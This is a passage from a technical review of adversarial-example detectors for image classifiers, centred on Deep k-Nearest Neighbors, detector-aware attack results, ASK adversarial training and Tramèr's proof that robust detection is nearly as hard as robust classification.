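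The calibration therefore worked as intended, but an operator who wants to reject at most 1% of benign inputs needs a threshold of about 0.01, which would let through more attacks than a higher one. Sitawarin and Wagner expect this trade-off to be worse for house numbers and traffic signs, because more benign images in those datasets have low credibility.

The share of attacks that pass could also be higher than 28%, because Sitawarin and Wagner looked for small changes that caused a wrong answer without trying to give that answer high credibility. An attacker may be able to increase credibility by making larger changes. In the last row of the table, average credibility rose to 0.38 with a larger $\ell_2$ change, more than half the benign average.

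They still conclude that credibility is a more robust sign of an attack than the softmax value of an ordinary network. This is plausible for digits, since attacked digits often get very high softmax values, but they give no softmax results for the same attacks. The conclusion also may not hold for newer networks, since a softmax threshold did better than neighbour votes on the vision transformer in the detector-blind tests.

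A follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), showed that the pair's first test, from 2019, had also overestimated robustness. They compared it with a new test on a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that told 3s from 5s by their pixels. With one neighbour, an exact but very slow method can find the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the average $\ell_2$ size of that change was 2.48. The changes found by the 2019 test averaged 3.43, which is 39% too large, and those found by the new test averaged 2.75, which is 11% too large.

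They then applied the new test to Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, to a version that uses only the embedding layer, and to a defence that joins the representations of all layers before searching for neighbours. None of the three appeared more robust than a network trained on attacked images, the approach of Mądry and colleagues, although all three could look robust under a weaker test.

### A test aimed at another detector

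One published result seems to contradict these findings. Cohen and colleagues ran what they call a white-box test on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The detection accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fell only from 93.5% to 91.0%, and that of their own detector, NNIF, fell from 92.0% to 90.8%. They conclude that NNIF is robust to an attacker who knows about it.

The test provides little evidence about neighbour votes because the attacker was trying to evade NNIF, which uses distances to the most helpful training examples, not neighbours' labels. An attack can change those distances without changing the neighbours' labels much. The 2.5-point drop for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was a side effect, and the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.3%.

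The attacker also knew less than in Sitawarin and Wagner's tests. Cohen and colleagues gave the attacker the network, the training data and the detection scheme, but not the detector's parameters, so the attacker did not have perfect knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Even for NNIF, the result therefore shows only that one attack with partial knowledge had little effect.

### Tests on larger networks

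Mizrahi and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison. They repeated their 2025 tests on the same three datasets and three networks, but with attackers who fully knew both the classifier and the detector. The table gives average F1 in per cent. Where it shows two detector-aware figures, they are for perturbation limits of 16 and 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Detector | Detector-blind | Detector-aware |
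|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Deep Neural Rejection with U-CAN | 90.1 | 70.0 |
| Autoencoder | 88.9 | 66.9 and 66.6 |
| Frequency filter | 86.4 | 54.8 and 55.8 |
| Patch shuffling | 65.3 | 59.4 and 60.5 |

The frequency filter detector removes some of the image's frequencies and checks whether the prediction changes. The patch shuffling detector makes the same check after rearranging pieces of the image.

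The F1 score of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fell by 10.9 points to 71.2%, while a detector that flagged every input in a balanced test would score 66.7%. At an F1 of 71.2%, a detector that caught 90% of attacks would also flag 63% of benign inputs. The F1 scores are optimistic because Mizrahi and colleagues again used the attacked images to choose the thresholds.

Neighbour votes lost most of their advantage on the vision transformer, where their average F1 fell from 88.3% to 70.7%. On each of the two older networks, it fell from about 79% to between 71% and 72%. On the mammal photographs, F1 was between 67.3% and 68.7% for all three networks, so the detector was hardly better than flagging every input.

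Most of the other detectors' results fell as far or further. Patch shuffling's results fell by less, but they started below 66.7%. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had the highest average in the detector-aware tests, but it may not be the hardest to evade, because the attacks differed between detectors and may not have been equally strong. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested both versions of Deep Neural Rejection with the attack designed for neighbour votes, reasoning that these detectors also rely on well-separated classes. An attack designed for Deep Neural Rejection might lower its results further.

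*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows the same pattern for a related detector, a Mahalanobis detector tested on images with large, visible changes that the network still classified correctly. The detector flagged 100% of them at first, but an attacker who knew about it evaded it with no drop in success rate. This is only indirect evidence about neighbour votes, because the detector measures distances to class averages and the images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Detector-aware tests are still used, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far relied on them in October 2026 for the final evaluation of their own detector.

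### Training the network to keep its neighbours

A defender can train the network to make the neighbour votes harder for an attack to change, rather than alter how the detector counts them. *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2021) takes this approach. Ordinary adversarial training uses images attacked to change the network's output. The ASK defence adds images attacked to change their neighbours in a chosen hidden layer, and penalises the network if these images' representations are not clearly closer to their own class than to others.

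Wang and colleagues tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors against an attacker who knew the network, the reference data, the layers used for voting and the number of neighbours. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the method still classified correctly, using votes from one or two blocks of layers. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

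| Blocks that vote | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ASK | Imagenette, adversarial training | Imagenette, ASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 35.1 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| Fourth | 36.7 | 43.6 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| Both | 41.0 | 45.9 | 34.5 | 35.8 |

The defence improved accuracy in every case, by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 4 points on Imagenette. It also raised the accuracy of the network's own output under PGD with the same limit, from 31.7% to 40.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.6% to 29.9% on Imagenette. However, the neighbours still gave the wrong class for more than half of the attacked images on both datasets.

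In the same experiments, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the third block's votes classified 60.7% of images correctly under Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, but only 35.1% under the new attack. Keeping the choice of layer secret also helped little. An attacker who knew only that the votes came from the third block, the fourth or both could still reduce accuracy to 38.6% for the third block and 37.1% for the fourth.

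Some images were much harder to attack than others. Wang and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image before the attack. All 50 had the same label for 86.9% of the images on which the attack failed, but for only 22.9% of those on which it succeeded. A mixed vote on a benign image may therefore be a sign that an attacker could easily change its class.

These are classification results, so they do not show how well a detector would work on the retrained network. A wrong class might win only narrowly, and a threshold on the agreement score could then still catch the attack, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

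### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detection may seem easier than robust classification because a detector does not have to work out the original class. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that can either name a class or reject the input. The system is robust on a benign input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

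- It accepts $x$ itself and gives the correct class.
- It either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version of $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$.

The first condition counts every rejected benign input as an error, so a system cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose the classifier receives an altered input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the original system accepts $x'$, the classifier uses its answer. If not, the classifier searches for any accepted input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and uses the answer for that one. The search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any input $x''$ that the search finds is also close enough to $x$:

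$$d(x, x'') \le d(x, x') + d(x', x'') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The system accepts $x''$, so by the second condition its answer must be correct.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within $\varepsilon/2$. These rejections lower accuracy on benign inputs, which can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

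The theorem can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is claimed to be robust on 90% of images when each pixel can change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists that is robust on 90% of images when each pixel can change by up to 4. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

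The theorem does not provide a practical classifier, because the search for an accepted input is usually far too slow for a neural network. In principle, a good detector could exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He therefore considers a surprising claim about detection as doubtful as the matching claim about classification, although this is a judgement about current methods rather than part of the proof.

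The theorem also concerns the worst change an attacker could find within the limit, so it does not conflict with high detection rates against attacks that ignore the detector. It does not cast doubt on the weak results for neighbour votes either. At a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors misclassified every attacked digit and accepted 43% of them at a threshold of 0.1. It was therefore robust on at most 57% of the images, so the theorem implies nothing surprising about classifiers at a limit of 0.15.
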